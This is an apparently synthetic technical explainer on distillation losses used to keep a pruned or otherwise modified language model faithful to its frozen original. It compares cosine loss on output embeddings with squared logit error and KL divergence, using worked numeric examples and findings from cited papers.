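# Keeping a Modified Language Model Faithful to the Original: Cosine and Logit Matching Losses

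## Modified models, frozen originals and what is compared

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers often change part of a finished model. They remove layers so that it needs less computation, replace one component with another, or train it to remove a single behavior. They usually want everything else to stay the same, but some of it usually changes too. A common remedy is to keep an unmodified copy of the model, run both copies on the same text, and train the modified copy to reproduce the numbers that the original computes.

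The technique is a form of knowledge distillation. Researchers mostly use distillation to transfer the abilities of a large network to a small one, so they call the large network the teacher and the small one the student. When the student starts as a copy of the teacher, "original model" and "modified model" are plainer names. Researchers have studied the technique mainly on compressed language models and image classifiers, so their findings may not fully apply to a lightly altered language model.

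### From text to next-token probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Take the text "She poured the tea into the" and follow its last token. The model looks up a vector for that token, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position alone. Both steps add their result to the vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), layer $\ell$ computes

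$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The vectors $h_\ell$ are the hidden states. After the last layer the model rescales the final one to a standard size, and the result is the output embedding $e$. The model then multiplies $e$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every row yields one score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

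$$z = W_U\, e, \qquad p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "cup", "pot" and "sink", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. The softmax would give them probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A real model computes a distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position, so a passage of a thousand tokens yields a thousand distributions.

The term "output embedding" has two meanings. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, used it for the topmost weight matrix, which is the unembedding matrix, and Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, still write of "output embedding matrices". Others, such as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), use it for the vector that the last layer computes for a token, which is close to the sense meant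 here. Software has the same ambiguity. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Get output embeddings out of a transformer model*, a user who wanted one vector per word found that the library's function of that name returns a linear layer. Some models also use a single matrix both for the first lookup and, transposed, for unembedding, as *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes. The matrix is part of the model and stays the same for any input text, while the output embedding in the sense meant here differs at every position.

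### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

Developers modify models in different ways. At NVIDIA, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, removed layers, attention heads and neurons from a model with 15 billion parameters to obtain models with 8 and 4 billion. *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed path that must reproduce the predictions of the original, frozen model. Other developers try to delete knowledge of a dangerous subject or add a behaviour through training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a model acquires an implanted preference from prose that resembles its pretraining data.

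Developers usually check a modified model with a benchmark, and they conclude that they have done little damage if it answers about as many questions correctly as before. But the score doesn't show which questions the model got right. Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly may fail on the same 20 questions or on two entirely separate sets of 20. In the second case, they disagree on 40 questions even though their scores are identical.

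*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2024) compared language models with copies that store their weights or internal values in fewer bits. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent across six such schemes and seven tasks. Yet under five of the six schemes, many answers flipped between correct and incorrect, up to 13.6 per cent of them.

Dutta and colleagues traced the near-balance between flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right to the model's confidence. A model's wrong answers tend to have a smaller margin over the runner-up, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at 4 bits, 5.0 per cent of the correct answers on MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam) changed, against 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones, some of which changed to the right option by luck. Perplexity, which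 summarises how well a model predicts a body of text, can also hide changes because it is based on an average, where gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. The hidden changes did matter to users, because the models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation. These findings concern compression, but gains and losses can cancel in any average, so the same thing could happen with a gentler modification.

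### The matching procedure

The remedy compares the two models directly and leaves correct answers out of it.

1. Copy the model and freeze one copy, so that its weights stay fixed throughout. This is the original model.
2. Modify the other copy. If the modification is itself a kind of training, it can run alongside the steps below.
3. Run both models on the same text. At each position both have read exactly the same preceding tokens, so any difference in their outputs comes from the models.
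4. Compare them position by position with a loss that is zero when they match. The comparison can use the direction of the output embeddings (the cosine loss), the logits (squared logit error) or the probabilities (KL divergence).
5. Average the loss over positions, adjust the modified model's weights slightly to reduce it, and go on to new text.

Muralidharan and colleagues cut their 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion parameters. Immediately afterwards, its KL divergence from the original was between 5.1 and 8.4, depending on which parts they had removed. Retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, a small amount for the field, reduced it to between 0.37 and 0.49. The same retraining only brought a randomly initialized network of that size from 12.3 down to 2.3, so much of the advantage comes from starting with the original's surviving weights.

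KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With $p$ for the original's next-token probabilities and $q$ for the modified model's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\bigl[\log p(v) - \log q(v)\bigr].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If a modification shifts the three logits of the tea example from 3, 2 and 0 to 2.5, 2.2 and 0, the probabilities of "cup", "pot" and "sink" become 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045, and the divergence is 0.052 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.056, so the order of the arguments matters. The form above, with the original first, is called the forward direction. It weights each token by the original's probability, so it penalises the modified model most for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely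 under the original. Many papers instead minimise the cross-entropy $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$, which leads to the same updates because it differs from the KL divergence only by a term that does not depend on the modified model.

### What the original's probabilities add

One could also repair a modified model by ordinary training on more text, using the next-token loss $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. The target at each position is then one token, while the matching target is a number for every token in the vocabulary. The extra numbers are useful because, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the relative sizes of a network's small probabilities carry much of what it has learned. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far more likely to be mistaken for a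 garbage truck than for a carrot. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) give a language example in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. To complete "the beginning of a beautiful", the model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to many other valid words, such as "future", "story" and "world", whereas a single training sentence contains only one of these words.

The slope of the matching loss with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$. For the next-token loss it is $q_i - 1$ if $i$ is the token that came next, and $q_i$ if it is not. Suppose that the tea sentence continues with "pot", which the modified model already rates more highly than the original does. A next-token update raises the logit of "pot" further (slope magnitude 0.594) and lowers that of "cup" (0.549), whereas a matching update raises "cup" (0.157) and lowers "pot" (0.147). Averaged over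 next tokens drawn from the original's distribution, next-token updates equal the matching update, so an update on a single such token is a noisy estimate of it. Human-written text does not follow that distribution, so next-token training on it pulls the modified model towards the human text wherever the two differ.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, analysed the effect of label noise in generalised linear models, which are far simpler than neural networks. In these models, training on a teacher's predictions and training on labels reach the same solution, but the label-trained estimates scatter more widely around it during training, and the difference grows with the randomness of the labels. They then trained a small GPT-2 model by both methods, with a medium-sized GPT-2 as the teacher. Training on the teacher's predictions reached a given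 loss in fewer steps on every kind of text they tried, and it saved the most steps where the next token was hardest to predict.

Matching the teacher's full distribution is not always better than training on single tokens sampled from it. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), training on sampled tokens recovered 84.2 per cent of the improvement that the teacher gained from experience placed in its prompt, and full matching recovered 82.0 per cent. This comparison measured task success, and a model can succeed at a task without closely imitating the original. The less likely tokens may matter more when close imitation is the aim. In early trials for *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, training converged reliably when the targets covered the full vocabulary, but never when they kept only the teacher's top 128 to 1,024 tokens.

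Matching also needs no labels. Any text already supplies its own next tokens as labels, so the main benefit for language models is that clumsy or mistaken passages can still be used. The modified model learns how the original responds to a passage rather than learning to write the passage itself. Matching does require access to the original's internal numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a developer can see only the text a model produces, the target is reduced to one token and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

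### Fidelity and generalisation

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often run together. Fidelity is how closely the modified model's predictions agree with the original's on inputs outside the training data. Generalisation is how well the modified model does on new inputs, judged by the correct answers. For fidelity they used two measures, here written for $n$ positions in a text:

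$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max p_t = \arg\max q_t\bigr], \qquad \text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t).$$

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token highest. In the tea example, both rank "cup" first, so top-1 agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.052 because the modified model has become less confident.

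Agreement figures need a baseline because unrelated models can agree often just by being accurate. Stanton and colleagues imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60 per cent of items, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70 per cent. As a control, they train a second student by the same procedure from an independent teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from the student and teacher both being accurate.

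The same average KL can correspond to very different numbers of changed top tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both quantities on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models. For small divergences, the share of positions where the top token changed was roughly a constant times the square root of the average KL, but the constant ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.04 could therefore mean fewer than 3 changed tokens in a hundred or more than 11. Much of this spread arises because a few positions account for most of the divergence on some texts, such as worked arithmetic problems. KL ranked copies of the same original on the same text almost perfectly by how many top tokens changed, but it put about one pair in nine in the wrong order when comparing across models and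 texts. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models and warns against assuming that the relation holds for them.

A modified model's fidelity does not determine its score either. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that were equally far from the original in KL on a set of arithmetic problems and had nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A modified model can outscore its original only by departing from it, because a perfect copy reproduces the original's mistakes. For someone who wants to change one behaviour and keep everything else, including the mistakes, fidelity is the quantity to track.

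### Early history

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, traces it to work from 2006 on "model compression", which trained one small model to stand in for a large ensemble. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks without the labels, using regression to reproduce the logits of deep ones. On a speech task, their shallow network had an error rate of 21.6 per cent, against 23.1 per cent for a comparable one trained on the labels. Hinton and colleagues instead compared probabilities softened by a temperature, and showed that matching logits is a limiting case of their method. Sanh and colleagues applied distillation to the pretraining of a language model. Their DistilBERT is 40 per cent smaller than BERT and keeps 97 per cent of its score on a set of language tasks. Its training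 loss combined softened probabilities and ordinary word prediction with a cosine term that aligns the two models' hidden states. More recent work on pruned models often uses fewer loss terms. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on a compressed Polish model, uses only KL divergence.

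## Matching output embeddings by direction

The cosine loss compares the two models one step before they produce logits. At each position in the matching text it takes the original's vector $t$ and the modified model's vector $s$, and it penalises the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$L_{\cos} = 1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{s \cdot t}{\|s\|\,\|t\|}.$$

The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians, the loss is close to $\theta^2/2$, so it becomes tiny well before the vectors line up. For example, a cosine of 0.995 gives a loss of 0.005, but the vectors are still 5.7 degrees apart. Developers can apply the same formula to the hidden states of earlier layers, or even to the logits.

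### A gradient that only turns the vector

Write $\hat s$ and $\hat t$ for the two vectors scaled to length one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the modified model's vector is

$$\nabla_s L_{\cos} = -\frac{1}{\|s\|}\,\bigl(\hat t - \cos\theta\;\hat s\bigr).$$

The bracket is the original's direction minus its component along $s$. Its dot product with $\hat s$ is $\cos\theta - \cos\theta = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $s$. Training therefore turns the vector towards the original's, but the loss does not depend on the vector's length. A vector ten times too long has the same loss as one of the right length pointing the same way. With a loss built on the plain dot product, the gradient can change length as well as direction, as *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) explains.

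The gradient has size $\sin\theta/\|s\|$. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, conclude that a step at right angles to a vector can only lengthen it, and that a longer vector turns less at the next step. In their simulations, long vectors slowed training far more than wide angles did. Their proof assumes the optimiser updates the vector directly. In a language model, the optimiser updates weights that all positions share, so the vector's length could drift either way, and the cosine loss would not correct it.

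### Where length drops out

Whether that drift matters depends on the layer. At the last layer it does not, because of the rescaling just before unembedding. Many current models divide the final hidden state $h$ by the root mean square of its entries and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight $g$:

$$e = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}.$$

Doubling $h$ doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so $e$ stays the same. Two final hidden states that point in the same direction therefore give the same output embedding and the same logits, whatever their lengths. Without this step, doubling the length of a state would double every logit. In the tea example, logits of 3, 2 and 0 would become 6, 4 and 0, and the probability of "cup" would rise from 0.705 to 0.879.

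The guarantee holds only if both models use the same $g$ and the same unembedding matrix. If the modification also trains the matrix, the models can produce different logits even when their output embeddings are identical and the cosine loss is zero. Freezing the normalisation weights and the matrix prevents this.

The hidden state's length does matter at earlier layers. Each attention or feed-forward step reads a normalised copy of the state but adds its result to the unnormalised one. The result is equally large whether the state is long or short, so it changes a short state's direction more. Suppose the original model's state is $(1, 0)$ and a layer adds $(0, 1)$, which turns the state by 45 degrees. If the modified model's state is $(0.5, 0)$, the cosine loss before that layer is zero, but adding the same $(0, 1)$ turns the state by 63 degrees.

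Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Prune&Comp* that hidden states of the wrong length can badly damage a model. In two Llama models, every layer made the hidden state longer, one early layer by more than 70 per cent, so removing a layer leaves the state too short for the layers that follow. When they removed 7 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B, its average perplexity on three text datasets rose from 8.5 to 58.4. Multiplying the states by a constant to restore their usual length, without any training, lowered perplexity to 37.4. A cosine loss at that same point would not have registered the wrong length or its correction, because multiplying a state by a constant does not change its direction.

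Ignoring length can also help. *PDTrim* (2025) chooses which parts of a model to remove by measuring how similar its hidden states are. In Qwen2.5-7B, the states grow longer with depth, which biases Euclidean distance. With 15 per cent of the parameters removed, the model scored 57.0 on the WinoGrande reasoning test when the choice was based on cosine similarity and 52.2 when it was based on Euclidean distance. Summing squared distances over all the layers of such a model would cause a similar bias, because the deepest layers would dominate the total.

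### What a small angle can hide

Even at the last layer, where length drops out, the loss treats all directions alike, and the unembedding matrix does not. Take an original output embedding of $(1, 0, 0)$ and two candidate tokens whose rows in the unembedding matrix differ by $(1, 20, 0)$. The gap between the two logits is the dot product of that difference with the output embedding, which is 1 here. If no other token has any real chance, the first token gets a probability of 0.731. Now turn the embedding by 5.7 degrees in various directions:

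| Output embedding | Cosine with original | Logit gap | Probability of first token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the original | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0 |
| (0.995, 0, 0.0998) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.730 | under 0.00001 |
| (0.995, 0.0998, 0) | 0.995 | 2.99 | 0.952 | 0.271 |
| (0.995, −0.0998, 0) | 0.995 | −1.00 | 0.269 | 0.463 |

The cosine loss is 0.005 in all three modified cases, even though the first barely changes the prediction, the second makes the model far more confident, and the third reverses its choice of token. The gradient also has the same size in each case, so it does not give more weight to the correction that matters more.

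The damage does have a ceiling. If the two output embeddings have equal length, the logit gap between tokens $a$ and $b$, with rows $w_a$ and $w_b$, can change by at most

$$\|w_a - w_b\|\;\|t\|\;\sqrt{2\,L_{\cos}}.$$

In the example, the ceiling is about $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, and the third and fourth rows of the table nearly reach it. The ceiling scales with the square root of the loss, so halving it requires cutting the loss to a quarter. To keep the change in the gap below 0.1 with the cosine loss alone, the cosine would have to reach about 0.99999.

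In the middle of a network, later layers can also magnify an error. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each layer's input and output, and then how much accuracy the model loses without that layer. Removing a layer passes on its input in place of its output, so this is the angle a cosine loss would measure between the cut model and the original at that point. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, hardly changes the direction of its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent over ten datasets. Across layers and datasets, the correlation between larger angles and larger losses of accuracy was only moderate in the model Pythia (0.46 in absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15).

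Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that no cosine distance above zero guarantees that a layer can be removed safely. For any such distance, they can construct a transformer whose accuracy falls from perfect to zero when it loses a layer with exactly that distance. These transformers are artificial, and the real ones in the study were not retrained after layers were removed. Still, the result is a good reason to also check the logits when a cosine loss on a middle layer is low.

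A high cosine may also be weak evidence of a match, because the vectors in a model tend to resemble one another anyway. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in several language models. In GPT-2, the average cosine between any two tokens beyond the first position was 0.623, so the baseline for judging a cosine of 0.9 between two models is well above zero. In *Align, Integrate, and Fire*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they trained a small network to turn speech into input vectors for a frozen language model. They subtracted the average target vector from both the predicted and target vectors before taking the cosine. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting a shared average of $(10, 0)$ they point in opposite directions. The same reasoning applies to a model's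 output vectors, though the correction is less urgent there because a modified copy starts out close to the original.

### DistilBERT and the choice of layers

The cosine loss entered language-model distillation with DistilBERT in 2019. Sanh and colleagues kept every second layer of BERT, which halved the copy's depth but left its vectors the same width, so they could compare the two models' hidden states directly. Removing the cosine term from their three-part loss lowered the average score on a set of language tasks by 1.46 points, from 77.0. Removing the softened probabilities lowered it by 2.96 points, and removing ordinary word prediction lowered it by only 0.31. Starting from random weights instead of BERT's own lowered it the most, by 3.69 points. These task scores measure generalisation, not fidelity to BERT. They also don't show whether a cosine term adds anything to a logit loss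 in today's far larger models.

Sanh and colleagues do not specify which layers they matched. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) conclude from the published code that it seems to use only the last layer. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) also halved BERT, but they applied the cosine loss at every matched layer, and only to the vector at the special first position that BERT uses to summarise its input. They thought that constraining every token's vector might restrict the small model too much. Adding the cosine loss to training on the original's probabilities raised accuracy on a paraphrase test from 77.2 to 79.7 per cent and gave smaller gains on two other tasks. On the task with the least training data, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 62.5 to 57.0 per cent.

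Which layers are paired seems to matter surprisingly little. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) cut 12-layer models to three layers and compared several pairings, including one that matched the layers in reverse order. On the inference task MNLI, a student that began with copied weights scored 77.4 per cent without any matching of hidden states, 79.7 with the layers in their natural order and 79.2 in reverse. They suggest this is because the original's layers mostly lie in the same general direction from the student's state, so matching any of them moves the student roughly the right way.

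For fidelity, though, the pairing of layers can't be arbitrary. Under a reversed pairing, even a perfect copy of the original would have a loss above zero, and training would push it away from the original. Yu and colleagues found that pulling a model roughly toward the original can improve its task scores, but their model had lost three quarters of its layers. A lightly modified model usually keeps all its layers, each with an obvious counterpart, so the main choice is how many to match. Matching only the last layer lets the model compute the same output in a different way, which a deliberate change of behaviour may need. Matching every layer also constrains the internal computation and is more likely to work against the change.

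### Projections and squared distances

When the two models' vectors have different widths, the angle between them is undefined. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) notes that direct matching then needs a learned projection, a matrix that maps one space into the other. *MTA* (2026), a method for distilling large language models, maps the student's states to the teacher's width and applies a cosine loss at selected layers. The loss gives more weight to the tokens that are most important in the teacher.

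When the modified model has the same width as the original, it is better to compare their states without a projection. A trainable projection can learn to undo a rotation of the modified model's states, so the loss can be minimal even when the states are rotated. The model would still apply its unembedding matrix to the rotated states, and the logits would be wrong.

The other common choice is squared distance, which *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (2025) uses on hidden states, along with KL divergence on the outputs. The two losses are closely related:

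$$\|s - t\|^2 = \bigl(\|s\| - \|t\|\bigr)^2 + 2\,\|s\|\,\|t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The first term penalises a difference in length, and the second is the cosine loss weighted by the product of the two lengths. *LM-SPT* (2025) draws the same distinction for speech features. When both vectors have length one, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine loss. Otherwise, squared distance gives more weight to positions where the vectors are long, while the cosine loss counts every position equally. Length matters before the last layer, so squared distance is the safer choice there, perhaps with each layer's error divided by the typical squared length of its states. The two losses should differ little at the output embedding, because normalisation has already fixed the scale.

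### Preserving angles in vision models

*Preserving Angles Improves Feature Distillation* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2025) directly compares the two losses on image models. Mannix and colleagues trained small student versions of DINOv2, a family of networks that turn a picture into a vector. The students' vectors were narrower than the original's. An earlier method, Proteus, projects the student's vectors up to the original's width, minimises the squared distance, and then discards the projection. Mannix and colleagues argue that some of what the student has learned is lost with it. Their method, CosPress, projects the original's vectors down instead. It trains that projection to preserve the cosines between different pictures' vectors, and trains the student to match the projected vectors with a cosine loss.

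The smallest CosPress student classified 74.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly by comparing them with their nearest neighbours, compared with 73.0 per cent for Proteus and 79.0 per cent for the original model. CosPress led Proteus by much more on a test of whether a model can tell unfamiliar kinds of picture from familiar ones. On clearly unfamiliar pictures, CosPress scored 91.0, Proteus 74.2 and the original 92.7, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

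Little of this seems to come from the cosine loss itself. When Mannix and colleagues kept their projection but trained the student with squared distance, classification accuracy was 74.2 per cent instead of 74.3, which is within the variation between runs. They did not repeat the test on unfamiliar pictures with squared distance, so the loss might still matter there. A lightly modified language model has vectors as wide as the original's, so it doesn't have the problem that CosPress mostly solves. The more relevant finding is that two students about one point apart in accuracy were 17 points apart on an ability that nobody had trained for directly.

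### Matching text embeddings

Vujanic and Rückstieß work with text models that produce one vector for a whole passage. Search engines use these vectors to find documents close to a query. Their method, LEAF, trains a student with 23 million parameters to reproduce the vectors of an original with 109 million. The loss is the unsquared distance $\|s - t\|$ between the student's vector and the original's. Both vectors have length one, so the loss depends only on the angle between them. A final linear layer expands the student's output to the original's width. Unlike the projection in Proteus, this layer stays in the finished model, so no trained weights are discarded.

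Leaving out the square changes the slope of the loss near the end of training, when the angle $\theta$ between the vectors is small. For unit vectors, the unsquared distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ approaches 1 as the angle shrinks, while the slope of the cosine loss, $\sin\theta$, approaches 0. A developer who needs a very close match might therefore prefer the unsquared distance at that stage, although Vujanic and Rückstieß did not compare the two directly.

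The student kept 96.1 per cent of the original's score on a standard set of search tasks. When the original encoded the documents and the student encoded only the queries, the pair kept 97.7 per cent, so the two models' vectors must be approximately interchangeable. The student's vectors were still about 0.3 away from the original's on average, a cosine of 0.955 and an angle of 17 degrees. Search can work despite this error because the right documents only have to rank above the others. Next-token prediction may be far more sensitive to it. With the two token rows in the table above, a distance of 0.3 could shift the logit gap by as much as 6.

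Vujanic and Rückstieß also tried adding DistilBERT's cosine loss on the last layer's hidden states to their own loss. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 55.3 on a small search test, compared with 60.7 without the addition. Their models, however, average the vectors of all the tokens in a passage to get the final vector, and many different sets of token vectors have the same average. Matching every token vector is therefore stricter than the task requires. A language model uses the output embedding at every position to predict a token, so the goal is to match each one.

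## Matching logits: squared error and KL divergence

A small rotation of the output embedding can reverse a prediction or barely affect it, depending on the rows of the unembedding matrix. A loss computed after that matrix accounts for this. Papers use the names "logit matching" and "logit distillation" for two different losses of this kind. Ba and Caruana minimise the squared error between raw logits. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), "logits distillation" means converting both models' logits to probabilities and minimising the KL divergence between them. The two losses penalise errors differently and can sometimes push the same logit in opposite directions.

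### Two losses and their gradients

Write $z$ for the original's logits at one position and $z'$ for the modified model's. The squared logit error and its gradient are

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \|z' - z\|^2 = \sum_v (z'_v - z_v)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{sq}}}{\partial z'_i} = 2\,(z'_i - z_i).$$

Some papers halve the squared-error sum or divide it by the vocabulary size, which only rescales it. For the KL divergence at temperature one, the gradient for token $i$ is $q_i - p_i$, the difference in probability used in the tea example. Unlike the squared-error gradient, which depends only on the token's own two logits, this gradient depends on the logits of every token, because the softmax divides each token's exponentiated logit by the sum over all tokens.

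Suppose the original's logits for three tokens are $(4, 2, 0)$, which give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the modified model's logits are $(2, 1, 0)$, its probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The squared-error gradient is $(-4, -2, 0)$, so training raises the first two logits. The KL gradient is $(-0.202, 0.127, 0.074)$, so training raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The two losses move the second logit in opposite directions because it is lower than the original's, even though the probability it gives is higher.

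The table compares these logits with two other modifications of $(4, 2, 0)$:

| Modified logits | Cosine loss on the logits | Squared logit error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.017 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0.116 |
| (4, 2, −3) | 0.170 | 9 | 0.032 |

In the first row, every logit has risen by one. A constant shift doesn't affect the softmax, so the predictions are identical and the KL divergence is zero, but the squared error is 3. In the second row, every logit has halved. The vector's direction is unchanged, so the cosine is 1, although the predictions are much less confident. In the last row, only the least likely token's logit has changed, which lowers its probability from 0.016 to 0.0008. This row has the largest squared error, but its KL divergence is less than a third of the one above.

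A cosine loss on the logits therefore leaves the model's confidence free, and KL divergence leaves free a constant added to all the logits at a position. Squared error leaves nothing free. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, argue that this strictness rules out perfectly good solutions, since a model whose logits are all too high by the same amount makes exactly the right predictions. The remedy is to subtract the average difference first. With $\delta_v = z'_v - z_v$, average $\bar\delta$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

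$$\|z' - z\|^2 = \sum_v (\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2 + V\,\bar\delta^2.$$

The first term is the centred squared error, and the second is the squared error due to the shift. The shifted logits $(5, 3, 1)$ have a centred error of 0 and a shift error of 3. For $(2, 1, 0)$, the centred error is 2 and the shift error is again 3.

A lightly modified model with a frozen unembedding matrix can make little use of this freedom to shift every logit equally. The shift would require a change in the output embedding that has the same dot product with every row of the matrix. Such a change usually doesn't exist when the matrix has hundreds of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns.

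### How much each token counts

When the two models are already close, the KL divergence is itself approximately a squared logit error:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v p_v\,(\delta_v - \bar\delta_p)^2, \qquad \bar\delta_p = \sum_v p_v\,\delta_v.$$

It differs from the centred squared error mainly in the weights. Squared error counts every token equally, while KL divergence counts each token in proportion to the original's probability for it. Under KL divergence, an error on a token with a probability of 0.5 counts 500,000 times as much as the same error on a token with a probability of one in a million. (Raising the temperature evens out these weights.)

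A language model gives nearly all tokens a low probability at any given position. Kim and colleagues found that only 0.0023 per cent of the probabilities a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 assigned over 16 passages were above 0.01. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, that is roughly one token per position. If the logit errors are similar in size across the vocabulary, the KL divergence depends mainly on a handful of tokens, while the squared error depends mainly on the tens of thousands of others.

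The improbable entries can still hold useful information. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, point out that KL divergence gives image classifiers very little gradient on improbable classes. They added a loss that rewards the student for ranking the classes in the teacher's order. In one set of tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.1 points in all 20 combinations of method and network pair. But a ranking of 100 kinds of object is probably more meaningful than a ranking of a hundred thousand word fragments that are very unlikely to come next.

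### What a small logit distance guarantees

The improbable tokens also reveal something about the model's internal vectors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study models that, like language models, compute each logit as a dot product $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ and then apply the softmax. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the output embedding and $g(y)$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. They centre the vectors $g(y)$ so that the logits $u(x)$ always sum to zero, which means that a constant shift costs nothing. Their logit distance between two models is the square root of the centred squared error, averaged over inputs:

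$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\, \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2.$$

Two models can make identical predictions with different internal vectors. Multiplying every output embedding by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to the unembedding vectors leaves all the logits the same. Earlier work proved that models with identical predictions can differ only in this way, provided that the output embeddings and the differences between unembedding vectors each span all the dimensions available to them. A linear map then turns one model's output embeddings into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues ask whether models with nearly the same predictions must also have nearly linearly related embeddings.

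If "nearly the same" means a small logit distance, the answer is yes. One of their theorems uses the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set of vectors into the other. For embeddings with $m$ dimensions,

$$m_{\text{CCA}} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their $m$ main directions. A further theorem bounds a stricter measure, $d_{\text{rep}}$. It takes the linear map implied by the two models' unembedding vectors, applies it to one model's embeddings and measures how far they land from the other's. With $k$ tokens in the vocabulary,

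$$d_{\text{rep}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Each choice of a reference token and $m$ other tokens gives a square matrix of differences between their unembedding vectors. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any of these matrices, meaning the least factor by which any of them stretches a vector. The theorem assumes that all these matrices are invertible.

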